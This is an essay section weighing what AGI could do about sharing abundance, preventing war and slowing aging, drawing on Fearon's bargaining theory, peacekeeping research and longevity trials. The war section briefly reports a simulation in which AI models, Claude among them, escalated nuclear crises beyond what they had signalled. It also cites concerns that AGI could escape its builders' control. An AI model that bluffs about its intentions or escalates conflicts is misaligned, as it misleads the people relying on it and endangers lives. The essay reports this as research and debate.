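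Bostrom discusses the same problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved most practical problems. He also discusses Thomas Malthus's concern that population growth could cancel out gains in output. If the population grows as fast as output, people don't get richer on average.

Abundance is still valuable despite these limits. A family that can't have the best view still benefits from a warm home and good health care. Competition for status can also hurt less when people care about different things, since one person can be the best singer in a choir and another the best player in a chess club. Governments can open a beautiful beach to everyone instead of selling it to the highest bidder. But people would still have to choose to live together in these ways, even with more intelligence or production.

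### Who would own the output?

Most people get their share of output by working. Pay for work makes up roughly 60% of income in the United States, and most of the rest goes to owners of companies, buildings and land. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, employers would have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs.

Suppose AI raises total output tenfold, but the share paid to workers falls from 60% to 5%. Their total pay would then equal 50% of the original output, down from 60%. Workers would be poorer even though the economy had grown tenfold, unless they also owned some of the machines or received money from the government.

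Partial automation could have the opposite effect. In the worked example, if machines do half the tasks for free, people are the only scarce input, so competition gives them nearly all the doubled output. Their wages keep rising as machines take over more tasks, until the machines can do the last ones too. Similarly, in the model in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages can keep growing if some work always remains for people, but collapse if machines learn to do everything. Automating the last tasks therefore removes the limit on output, but it also removes most people's main source of income. Even before that, people who lose their jobs may not be able to do the work that remains.

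Governments could share the gains through taxes or public ownership. Alaska, for instance, invests part of its oil revenue and pays nearly every resident a yearly dividend. If American output per person rose tenfold from $75,000, a 5% tax would fund a yearly payment of $37,500 to every person. The tax would be harder to collect if the owners of AI also had great political power.

National taxes would do little for people in countries that own no AI. A government in Malawi can't tax a data centre in Texas, so Malawians would still depend on lower prices, trade and transfers from abroad. World output per person is already more than 15 times the extreme poverty line, yet hundreds of millions of people live below that line. A tenfold increase in output wouldn't entitle them to a share of it, though it would make that share cheaper to provide.

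## War: bargaining, trust and shifting power

Making the world richer would not necessarily make it peaceful, because military power is a positional good, and a state is strong only if its rivals are weaker. AGI could do a lot to prevent war if leaders fight because they misjudge each other, but much less if they fight because they can't trust each other. It might even cause a war by giving the first country to build it a sudden advantage.

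### How much war there is

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden counts fighting over a government or territory as an armed conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a year, and as a war if it kills at least 1,000. *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. In the other 57, governments fought rebels or other armed groups.

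Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. About 153,600 died in conflicts involving states, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Governments and armed groups deliberately killed 76,500 civilians, more than five times as many as in 2024, largely because of the massacres in El Fasher, Sudan. Fighting between groups such as Mexican drug cartels killed the remaining 14,500.

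These totals are uncertain. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) also uses UCDP data but gives more than 255,000 deaths. The totals leave out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. Even so, violence on this scale causes only about 0.4% of the world's deaths. War is more worrying than that figure suggests, mainly because a few enormous wars have caused most war deaths, and a nuclear war could be worse than any of them.

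### Fearon's puzzle

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon therefore asks why rivals don't agree to roughly the likely outcome without fighting.

Suppose states A and B both claim territory worth 100. A would win a war with a 60% chance, the winner would take everything, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both of them than war. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* percent and the two sides' losses would be *a* and *b*, the range of possible deals runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, so it is wider when war would be more destructive.

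Most rivals do reach a deal. The economist Christopher Blattman stresses this in *Why We Fight* (2022) because people who study only wars will overestimate how hard peace is. He cites Fearon and David Laitin, who counted African ethnic groups that lived close enough together to fight. They found about one major outbreak of violence a year for every 2,000 pairs of groups.

Fearon considers three reasons why even rational leaders might miss a deal: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

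### Private information and bluffing

Leaders know more about their own army and determination than their rivals do, and they can get a better deal by exaggerating both. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B would let A have up to 70 in the first case and up to 90 in the second. A can safely demand 70, or demand 90 and risk a war that would be worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 90 is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78 on average. That is more than 70, so A rationally accepts a 30% risk of war.

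B can't remove the risk by saying that war would cost it only 10, because it would say so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves that in a similar model, such announcements don't change the risk of war.

His main historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. The Russians refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japanese leaders knew this was wrong, partly because their spies had studied Russia's forces in the region. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared.

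An AGI might reduce this kind of misjudgement by estimating an army's strength from satellite images, factory output and intercepted messages more accurately than human analysts do. It might also examine both sides' secrets and tell them only which deals would be better for both than war. However, each side would have to trust the system, and each would be tempted to give it false data. Governments would also use AI to hide their forces and invent convincing bluffs, so it is unclear whether rivals would know more about each other.

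Better information doesn't always prevent war, either. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that ignorance doesn't easily explain long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side knows the other well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Before the Second World War, British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions to him. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight, because they realised that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

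### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose A's chance of winning is 60% today but will soon fall to 30%, perhaps because B is building a larger army. Later deals will give A only 20 to 40. A can expect 50 by fighting now, so it prefers war today to waiting.

B would gladly promise A 55 forever, because that would leave B with 45, when it can expect only 30 from war. But A knows that once B is stronger, it can threaten war and demand more. As Fearon puts it, A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

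Powell shows that peace is impossible in such cases when the shift in power is larger than the total losses from war. In the example, the amount B can expect from fighting rises by 30, while a war would destroy only 20. If A's chance fell only to 45%, later deals would give A between 35 and 55, and peace would be possible if B left A with at least 50.

Whether a deal is possible also depends on how fast power shifts. B could try to avoid war by letting A have the whole territory until B grows stronger. If a tenth of the territory's value comes before then, A gets 10 before the shift and at most 36 afterwards, for a total of 46, so it still prefers to fight. If a fifth comes before then, A can get up to 20 + 32 = 52, and a deal becomes possible.

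German leaders faced a decline of this kind in 1914. They feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger, which would let Russia force Austria-Hungary to give way in the Balkans without a war. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war but wasn't enough to cause it. A more recent example is Ukraine, which gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil after Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukrainians have good reason to ask what would stop Russia from using a ceasefire to rearm.

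A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates another commitment problem. If A would win 75% of the time by attacking first but only 45% of the time if B did, A would need at least 65 to hold back. B would hold back only if A got no more than 55, so neither could trust the other to keep any deal. Fearon doubts that the advantage has ever been this extreme, even in 1914, but thinks a smaller one can make war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both would keep. AI could increase the advantage, for example by finding ways to disable an enemy's radar and communications in the first hour.

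AGI couldn't solve these problems just by understanding them better. In the example, A and B already know everything relevant and still fight, and a smarter adviser would only confirm that A should attack. AGI might help design a better guarantee, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

Some disputes seem to be about things that can't be divided, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three explanations for war, because states can usually offer money or concessions on something else. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have avoided wars by drawing lots for building contracts. Powell argues that these disputes are really commitment problems too. If A and B can't divide a territory worth 100, they could hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting it all. The lottery is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better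 for both than war, but the loser might refuse to hand over the territory. AGI might think of compromises that nobody has tried, but people who regard a place as sacred may find any trade insulting.

### Causes outside the model

Fearon's model treats each state as a single rational decision-maker. Blattman keeps uncertainty and commitment problems as causes of war and adds three more: leaders who don't suffer its consequences, rewards such as revenge or glory, and misperceptions.

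A deal can become impossible when a leader would gain from a war and bear none of its losses. In the original example, A needs at least 50 because the country would lose 10 in a war. Suppose instead that A's ruler would lose nothing and that a war would help him stay in power, which is worth 15 to him. He will then refuse anything below 75, while B will give up no more than 70. AGI could make this worse, because a ruler with autonomous weapons needs fewer soldiers and so depends less on people who might refuse to fight.

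Misperceptions are a more promising target. People often overestimate their own side and assume the worst about the other, and a good adviser could challenge both errors if a leader was willing to listen. Revenge is harder to deal with, because someone who wants an enemy to suffer may fully understand the consequences.

Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair also tested a cheap remedy in an experiment in 246 towns in rural Liberia. Some of the towns received training in how to negotiate and settle disputes, mostly about land. A year later, those towns had resolved more of their disputes and had less violence, but they also had more cases of people punishing suspects without a trial. Disputes between neighbours are very different from wars, but the study shows that people can learn to bargain better without new technology.

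### What UN peacekeepers achieve

Peacekeepers are one existing answer to commitment problems. Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, studied ceasefires in civil wars between 1989 and 1999, comparing how long peace lasted with and without peacekeepers. She allowed for differences such as how the war had ended and how deadly it had been. In an interview, Legatis's *Q&A* (2011), she said that peacekeeping halves the risk of renewed war. Peacekeepers give each side more to lose by attacking and reassure it that the other isn't secretly preparing an attack. They also stop accidents from escalating and discourage the government from shutting its former enemies out of politics.

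These effects are hard to measure because the UN doesn't choose its missions at random. Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile, so simply comparing places with and without them makes them look less useful than they are. On the other hand, rivals who agree to let them in may already want peace more than those who refuse. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti dealt with part of the problem by comparing countries with missions to similar countries without them. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war, but found no clear evidence that missions ended ongoing wars.

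Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon studied how UN troops affect the number of deaths while a civil war is still being fought. In a 2013 paper, they analysed monthly data on African civil wars from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in a typical conflict with no UN troops and fewer than two with 8,000. In a 2014 paper, they estimated that 10,000 troops reduce battle deaths by more than 70%.

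The first result is hard to take literally, because the UN may manage to send large forces mainly when the worst killing is over. Matthew Kocher published a critical re-analysis, and the three researchers replied. But many other studies also link peacekeepers to less violence. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed this research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that the link is remarkably strong, despite well-known problems with the missions. They want researchers to stop asking whether peacekeeping works and study which kinds of mission work best.

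*Peacekeeping*, an article in the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, questions whether peacekeeping missions help the two sides reach a lasting settlement. If peacekeepers make a stalemate comfortable, leaders have less reason to settle. UN troops have been in Cyprus since 1964, for example, and the island remains divided. Most people would still prefer a quiet stalemate to a war.

More peacekeeping would probably save many lives. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) simulated what would have happened if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013. They estimated that this would have reduced major conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with having no peacekeepers. That is about $1.3 million per life, counting only deaths in battle.

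Governments are instead cutting back on peacekeeping, and reversing that doesn't require AGI. The peacekeeping budget for the year to June 2026 was about $5.4 billion, roughly 0.2% of world military spending. In October 2025 the UN announced that it would withdraw about a quarter of its peacekeepers, or 13,000 to 14,000 soldiers and police, mainly because the United States was paying much less than expected.

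Money alone wouldn't extend peacekeeping to every war, though. Missions usually need consent from the host government and approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Peacekeepers could not have stopped the invasion of Ukraine, which accounted for about 62% of battle deaths in 2025.

### How AGI might help

Earlier warnings would give mediators and peacekeepers more time. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo already use machine learning to publish monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. Such systems are good at predicting continued violence, but much worse at predicting a new war in a peaceful country.

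Part of this difficulty may be permanent. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that rivals take everything they can both see into account when they bargain, so war starts because of things they can't both see. To an outsider, the start of a particular war would therefore look random. An AGI with access to private messages might predict war better than chance, but a government that believed a forecast of attack might attack first.

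AI might also make a good mediator. The best evidence comes from the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticised it, and the AI wrote a final version.

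More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. But the human mediators were other participants with no professional training. More importantly, nobody had to give anything up or keep a promise. The experiments suggest that AI can help people find a compromise, which is useful when a deal exists and they haven't noticed it. They don't show that warring parties would keep to an agreement.

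Current AI models also don't reliably favour peace. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had several of them play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. One of them, Claude, did what it had signalled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An AI mediator that understands bluffing can also bluff, though a simulation is a poor guide to what a government would do with AI advice.

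Better monitoring is a more direct answer to mistrust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes computer chips that could help verify agreements about AI, and models why a state might break one. In the model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an AI race is worth more, but the race might end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing and the risk of disaster is 20%. If a cheater can build a big lead before anyone notices, giving it a 90% chance of winning, cheating is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.44, which is more than keeping the agreement. If rivals notice at once and the cheater's chance is only 50%, cheating is worth 0.8, which is less.

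Inspectors could apply the same logic to missiles or troops, with AI searching satellite images for violations. Much of this depends more on good sensors and access to sites than on AGI. Monitoring also works best against secret cheating. In the example of A and B, everybody can see B growing stronger, and inspections wouldn't stop B from demanding a better deal.

Bostrom's hope that superintelligence could help governments avoid war is therefore most plausible for wars that start from misjudgement. To remove commitment problems as well, the AI would need the power to punish any state that broke a deal, so governments would have to give it enough weapons to defeat any one of them. Many would refuse, especially if a rival had built the AI.

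### Would a race to AGI cause a war?

Amodei concedes that every side in a conflict can use AI. If two armies both become twice as effective, neither is safer, and a war between them may kill more people.

The larger danger comes when one side expects to pull ahead. Amodei predicts that a country three years behind in AI might be hopelessly outmatched. A shift in power that large and fast is the kind that makes deals fail. Suppose A and B are equally strong and are disputing something worth 100, but AGI will soon give B a 95% chance of winning a war. If each side would lose 20 by fighting, A can expect 30 by attacking now and at most 25 from any later deal, so it attacks.

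Nuclear weapons change this calculation. If war would do 60 worth of damage to each side, A would expect −10 from attacking and would prefer almost any peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The paper adds that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. That second reason not to go to war would disappear as leaders began to take AGI seriously.

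States have attacked a rival's technology before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. But an attack on a data centre might be much smaller than a war, and a government might hope to avoid retaliation.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if any state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres, and that no state would try knowing this. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation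 that helped to deter war between the superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what they would do at each stage and to build data centres away from cities. They also want to stop terrorists from getting AI chips and dangerous systems.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness. A state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss, but to stop a rival from building superintelligence it would have to strike first, based on a guess about how close the rival was. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have raised the problem of deciding what would justify a strike. A government might strike too early because of a false alarm, or too late because the rival had hidden or copied its system. If sabotage delayed the rival by only a few months, the attacker would have to keep repeating it. The threat of attack could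 discourage a reckless race, but it could also lead to war.

Amodei's coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", takes the opposite approach. It would keep its lead partly by denying rivals advanced chips, and would share AI's benefits with them only if they stopped competing. He hopes this could produce an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

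In Fearon's terms, the weaker side would have to accept a promise that the coalition will be free to break. A Chinese government might believe that today's American leaders would share the benefits of AI, but worry that their successors would not. It would be most tempted to act before the coalition's lead became decisive. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by limiting its growth in power or transferring some of that power to its rival, but a coalition that did this would give up the superiority it was seeking.

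The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, objects that in an AGI race between the United States and China, "the only winners will be machines". He thinks neither country could control the AGI it built, so building it first would be no victory. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks Amodei's division of the world into democracies and autocracies as "childlike". It argues that fear of the other side gives companies an excuse to rush, much as fear of commercial rivals does. But an AI-powered dictatorship is just as frightening if the division is childlike, and a critic of the entente has to explain how to prevent one. Tegmark's objection is more serious, because if he is right about control, the plan fails even if the coalition builds AGI first.

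The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It didn't attack the Soviet Union, although a few prominent people suggested it, and the Soviet Union didn't attack to stop it from building more bombs. But Stalin still refused to accept international control of the bomb, and he built his own. The United States had few bombs in those years and couldn't have used them to disarm the Soviet Union without a major war. Rivals would have much more reason to fear a superintelligence that could disarm them without one.

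*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could reassure rivals by committing in advance not to use such an advantage to crush them. If rivals were sure that the United States would gain this power and wanted to use it, making a believable commitment would be very difficult and might require technical breakthroughs. The paper considers it more realistic that rivals would be unsure, in which case a partial guarantee may be enough to keep them from attacking. One possible guarantee is an AI that refuses orders to start a war and that foreign inspectors can examine. The inspectors would need proof that the AI's owners could not retrain it after the inspection, and nobody yet knows how to provide that.

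## Aging: biology, trials and money

Governments already know some ways to reduce hunger, poverty and war, even when they don't use them, but nobody has yet shown that any treatment slows aging in people. Aging is therefore the hardest case for those who say the world can do without AGI, because political will alone can't solve it. People disagree about why scientists haven't found a treatment. AGI could help enormously if they mainly lack good ideas, but much less if they lack data, patients and time.

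### Why curing diseases adds so few years

In 1825 the British mathematician Benjamin Gompertz noticed that an adult's mortality hazard, the chance of dying within a given year, rises with age at a steady percentage rate. In rich countries it now doubles about every eight years. If the hazard at some adult age is *h*, then *x* years later it is

*h* × 2ˣᐟ⁸

Someone with a 1% chance of dying at 60 has a 2% chance at 68, 4% at 76 and 8% at 84. If medicine halved the risk at every age, that person would reach 2% at 76 instead of 68. Every level of risk would come eight years later, so people would live eight years longer on average. Adding 40 years would take five halvings, or a 32-fold cut in risk.

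Curing a single disease does much less. Cancer causes about a fifth of American deaths. If a cure removed a fifth of the hazard at every age, people would gain only 8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 2.6 years, because most of those it saved would soon die of something else. Slowing aging instead lengthens the time the hazard takes to double. The table applies each change from age 28, for people who would otherwise have a 1% hazard at 60.

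| Change | Age that half of people outlive |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| No cancer | 83 |
| No cancer or heart disease | 87 |
| Hazard halved at every age | 89 |
| Hazard cut 32-fold at every age | 121 |
| Hazard doubles every 16 years | 118 |
| Hazard doubles every 24 years | 149 |

Amodei's forecasts for cancer and lifespan are very different claims, because AI could eliminate 95% of cancer deaths and still leave people almost as far from living to 150 as they are now. To reach 150, people would have to age at about a third of the current rate. A 60-year-old whose risk of death began to double every 16 years would gain only about ten years of life, so people who are already old need a treatment that reverses some of the damage.

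Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that medicine has so far helped people live longer with their diseases. Treatments that slow aging in animals postpone the diseases themselves and raise the maximum lifespan as well as the average. The human maximum has not risen. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122.

In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) examined whether life expectancy rose faster between 1990 and 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived people, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains had slowed almost everywhere. The Gompertz pattern predicts this slowdown in countries where few people die young, because adding a year to life expectancy there requires cutting death rates at every age by about 8%. Unless someone finds a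 way to slow aging, the researchers think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men in any generation will reach 100. But nobody had a treatment for aging during the period they studied, so the data can't be used to judge how well one would work.

Amodei hopes that people who live to 150 might reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life for every year that passes. The longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey popularised the term, and in *Escape Velocity* (2004) he expected a modest success in extending life to lead to much larger ones. By the Gompertz arithmetic, death rates at each age would have to fall by about 8% every year for as long as people wanted to live. Cancer death rates have fallen by 2% a year. If death rates from all other causes fell as fast, people would gain less than three months for each year they lived.

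Human lifespan may also have a limit that better treatment of diseases can't raise. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* cites a study of blood markers which concluded that the body would lose its ability to recover somewhere between the ages of 120 and 150, even in ideal conditions. That result extrapolates from younger people, since nobody has lived long enough to check it. Amodei replies that some turtles live for 200 years, so biology sets no universal limit. But turtles evolved long lives over millions of years, and their example doesn't show how to extend the life of a human adult.

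### What works in animals

Aging can be altered, at least partly. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* describes how scientists nearly doubled the lifespan of worms by silencing one gene involved in insulin signalling. Other researchers remove senescent cells, which have stopped working properly but still release substances that inflame nearby tissue.

The most careful tests of drugs come from the Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging. Three laboratories give the same compound to genetically varied mice and record how long they live, which makes it easier to spot a fluke. The best-known success is rapamycin, which helps prevent organ rejection in transplant patients. At the highest dose in a 2014 study, it raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. In earlier work, it lengthened life even when the mice started taking it at 20 months,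 roughly age 60 in humans. Acarbose, a diabetes drug, added 22% in males but only 5% in females. Most of the compounds tested, including the once-popular resveratrol, did not lengthen life.

Amodei writes that existing drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. In the programme's mice, median lifespan rose by about a quarter, and maximum lifespan rose by less. Even a quarter would add about 20 years to a human life, but mice are a poor guide to humans. Many laboratory mice die of cancer, for instance, so a drug that slows tumours can look like one that slows aging.

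Monkeys are more like us than rodents are, but they live much longer. In the late 1980s, two American teams began feeding rhesus monkeys about 30% fewer calories, which lengthens life in many rodents. More than 20 years later, the team in Wisconsin reported that its monkeys lived longer, while the team at the National Institute on Aging found no clear benefit. Differences in diet may explain the disagreement, but a new experiment to check that would take another 20 years or more. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told the news site Transformer that there is no practical way to measure primate lifespans on a large scale.

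### The first trials in people

Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine wants to test metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in a trial called TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin). About 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes would take metformin or a placebo for six years. Researchers would measure how soon participants died or developed conditions such as heart disease, cancer and dementia. If metformin delayed several of these, that would suggest it acts on aging itself.

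Barzilai and his colleagues proposed the metformin trial in the mid-2010s, and a decade later they were still looking for the money. No company has much reason to pay for it, because metformin's patents have expired. The drug may also fail to slow aging. In the Interventions Testing Program, metformin alone did not significantly lengthen mice's lives. A British study found that diabetics on metformin outlived similar people without diabetes, but later Danish research did not confirm this.

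Partial reprogramming is a much more ambitious approach. As cells age, they change which genes they use. Scientists can reset an adult cell to an embryo-like state by switching on a few genes, but a fully reset cell loses its specialized type. In an adult, full reprogramming produces unwanted types of cell in the wrong places, according to Technology Networks. In partial reprogramming, scientists stop the process earlier, hoping to make the cell younger without changing its type.

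Life Biosciences, a company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, is testing this in the eye. Sinclair's team had restored vision in rodents with injured optic nerves, according to *First Human Cellular Reprogramming Trial Cleared by the FDA*. American regulators approved the human trial in January 2026, and by June the first patient had received the treatment, ER-100. LongevityWiz's *The First Human Has Been Subject to Partial Reprogramming in a Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that the trial is for adults with glaucoma or optic nerve damage caused by poor blood flow. As a phase 1 trial, it mainly tests safety.

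Even if ER-100 restores sight, treating a whole body is far harder than treating an eye. Reprogramming must go far enough to rejuvenate a cell, but not so far that the cell could turn cancerous. In *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, the cancer cell biologist Shorrocks is sceptical that researchers can strike that balance in every tissue. The evidence on lifespan is also limited. Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues (2024) gave a reprogramming treatment to 124-week-old mice and doubled their median remaining life from about 9 weeks to 18.5, which made their whole lives only about 7% longer.

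### How long a longevity trial takes

Suppose a drug makes people age half as fast, so that their annual risk of death doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. Researchers give it to 1,500 people aged 70 and give a placebo to another 1,500 people of the same age. Both groups start with the same risk, about 2.4% a year, and the gap between them grows slowly.

| Length of trial | Deaths with placebo | Deaths with the drug |
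|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 256 | 226 |
| 12 years | 592 | 468 |

After six years the difference is 30 deaths. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, and researchers would usually want a gap of about 40 before trusting the result. After 12 years the drug's benefit is clear. A larger trial can shorten the wait but not eliminate it. With 30,000 people, six years would be enough, but three probably wouldn't.

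A trial could detect the benefit of a drug that reversed aging much faster. If the drug immediately lowered 70-year-olds' risk of death to that of 54-year-olds, about nine people in the treated group would die in the first year, compared with 37 in the placebo group. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit, and that outstanding drugs get through quickly. This is true of a drug that reverses aging, but not of one that only slows it, because the benefit of slowing aging takes years to build up, however well the drug works.

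The other way to save time is to measure something that changes sooner than the death rate. Researchers have built "epigenetic clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. If a drug turned back a reliable clock in six months, researchers would not have to wait 12 years for a result. Amodei thinks such reliable biomarkers may be the most important thing missing from aging research. He adds that they must not be "Goodhart-able", a reference to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target.

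A drug can improve a biomarker and still harm patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. When a large American trial later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. Doctors could make the same mistake with an epigenetic clock if a drug changed the marks on DNA without repairing the body.

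Validating an aging clock takes a long trial, because researchers need to know whether people live longer when a drug turns back their clocks. As Transformer points out, powerful AI could help find biomarkers that would speed up trials, but the data would have to come from trials that run at today's speed.

### Amodei's case for more and better researchers

Amodei expects the largest gains to come well before the trials. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that gives them a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, better microscopes, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T, a therapy that re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers, which AGI would supply.

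He gives several reasons to think that talent is the bottleneck. The same few people often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill. Many of the projects were small and poorly funded, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at the same time. Repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because a scientist who makes one famous discovery, even by luck, then gets better students, equipment and funding for the next.

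His forecast for lifespan needs more than this. He said at Davos in January 2025 that AI might double human lifespan in five to ten years, assuming that ordinary science would do it in a century, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* (2025). The slowing gains that Olshansky's team found are evidence against that assumption. A doubling would also take decades to confirm. A 70-year-old treated in 2036 would not turn 150 until 2116. Until then, doctors could observe only that fewer treated people were dying than expected.

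### Javorsky's test

Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Aguirre co-founded. Her essay *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), also published as *AI vs Cancer*, challenges the assumption that medicine is short of intelligence. She suggests asking of any unsolved problem whether a lack of intelligence is holding it back. If not, we should find out what is, and if so, we should ask whether existing AI could supply enough. She writes about cancer, but most of her argument applies at least as strongly to aging.

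Her main historical evidence is that medical knowledge has grown rapidly without producing many more cures. She cites estimates that it doubled every 50 years in the 1950s and every 73 days by 2020, while the number of new drugs approved each year stayed roughly flat. The 73-day figure can't describe useful knowledge, because it implies 32-fold growth in a year, far more than anyone thinks doctors' understanding of disease grew in 2020. It is closer to a measure of how much researchers publish. If approvals stayed flat while papers multiplied, that is a reason to doubt that more papers will help, but it is little evidence about what better scientists could do.

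Javorsky also says that cancer mortality has remained largely flat, which conflicts with Amodei's figure of a 2% decline each year. Amodei is closer on the risk to a person of a given age. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, but the number of deaths has stayed high because the population has grown and aged. Progress has also been very uneven. When Javorsky's father developed oesophageal cancer, about 20% of patients survived for five years, compared with 21.9% 14 years later.

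Javorsky's argument about data is stronger. Hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing, and she says that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. An AI trained on those records and papers would learn their errors too. Aging researchers have no dataset like the one AlphaFold learned from, and building one would mean following the same people for many years. The closest is UK Biobank, which has tracked the health of 500,000 people for about 20 years. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky praised it as the kind of public investment that lets ordinary machine learning make useful predictions. Researchers can use UK Biobank to find which biomarkers predict death, but they still need trials to learn whether changing one prevents death.

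She then turns to complexity. Biologists have no rules for the whole body like the laws that let physicists calculate a great deal. By her estimate, even computers covering the Earth would take as long as the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. But useful predictions rarely need a full simulation. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures without calculating the movement of every atom. Such predictions do require good data, so the problem of complexity is largely a problem of measurement.

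Her last argument is that a company can earn more from a treatment that patients take for life than from a single cure. A company with a drug that slowed aging would also have no clear way to get it approved for that purpose, because American regulators approve drugs for particular diseases and don't treat aging as one. Lawmakers could change this without AI.

### What each side can answer

Amodei anticipated the objection about data. He envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that invents new instruments and directs experiments, and he says people are wrong to picture it only analysing the data it receives. Most of the discoveries on his list are ways to measure or alter cells, so data are scarce partly because the inventions he expects from AI don't exist yet. This is a good answer for anything scientists can measure quickly in a dish.

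Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that AI can produce any number of new molecules, but nobody can increase the number of patients available to test them. She also rejects the COVID-19 vaccines as a model for cancer or aging. Scientists had already spent over a decade developing the vaccine technology. People who caught the virus fell ill within 7 to 10 days, so trials could produce results in months. In most trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to follow patients for five or six years.

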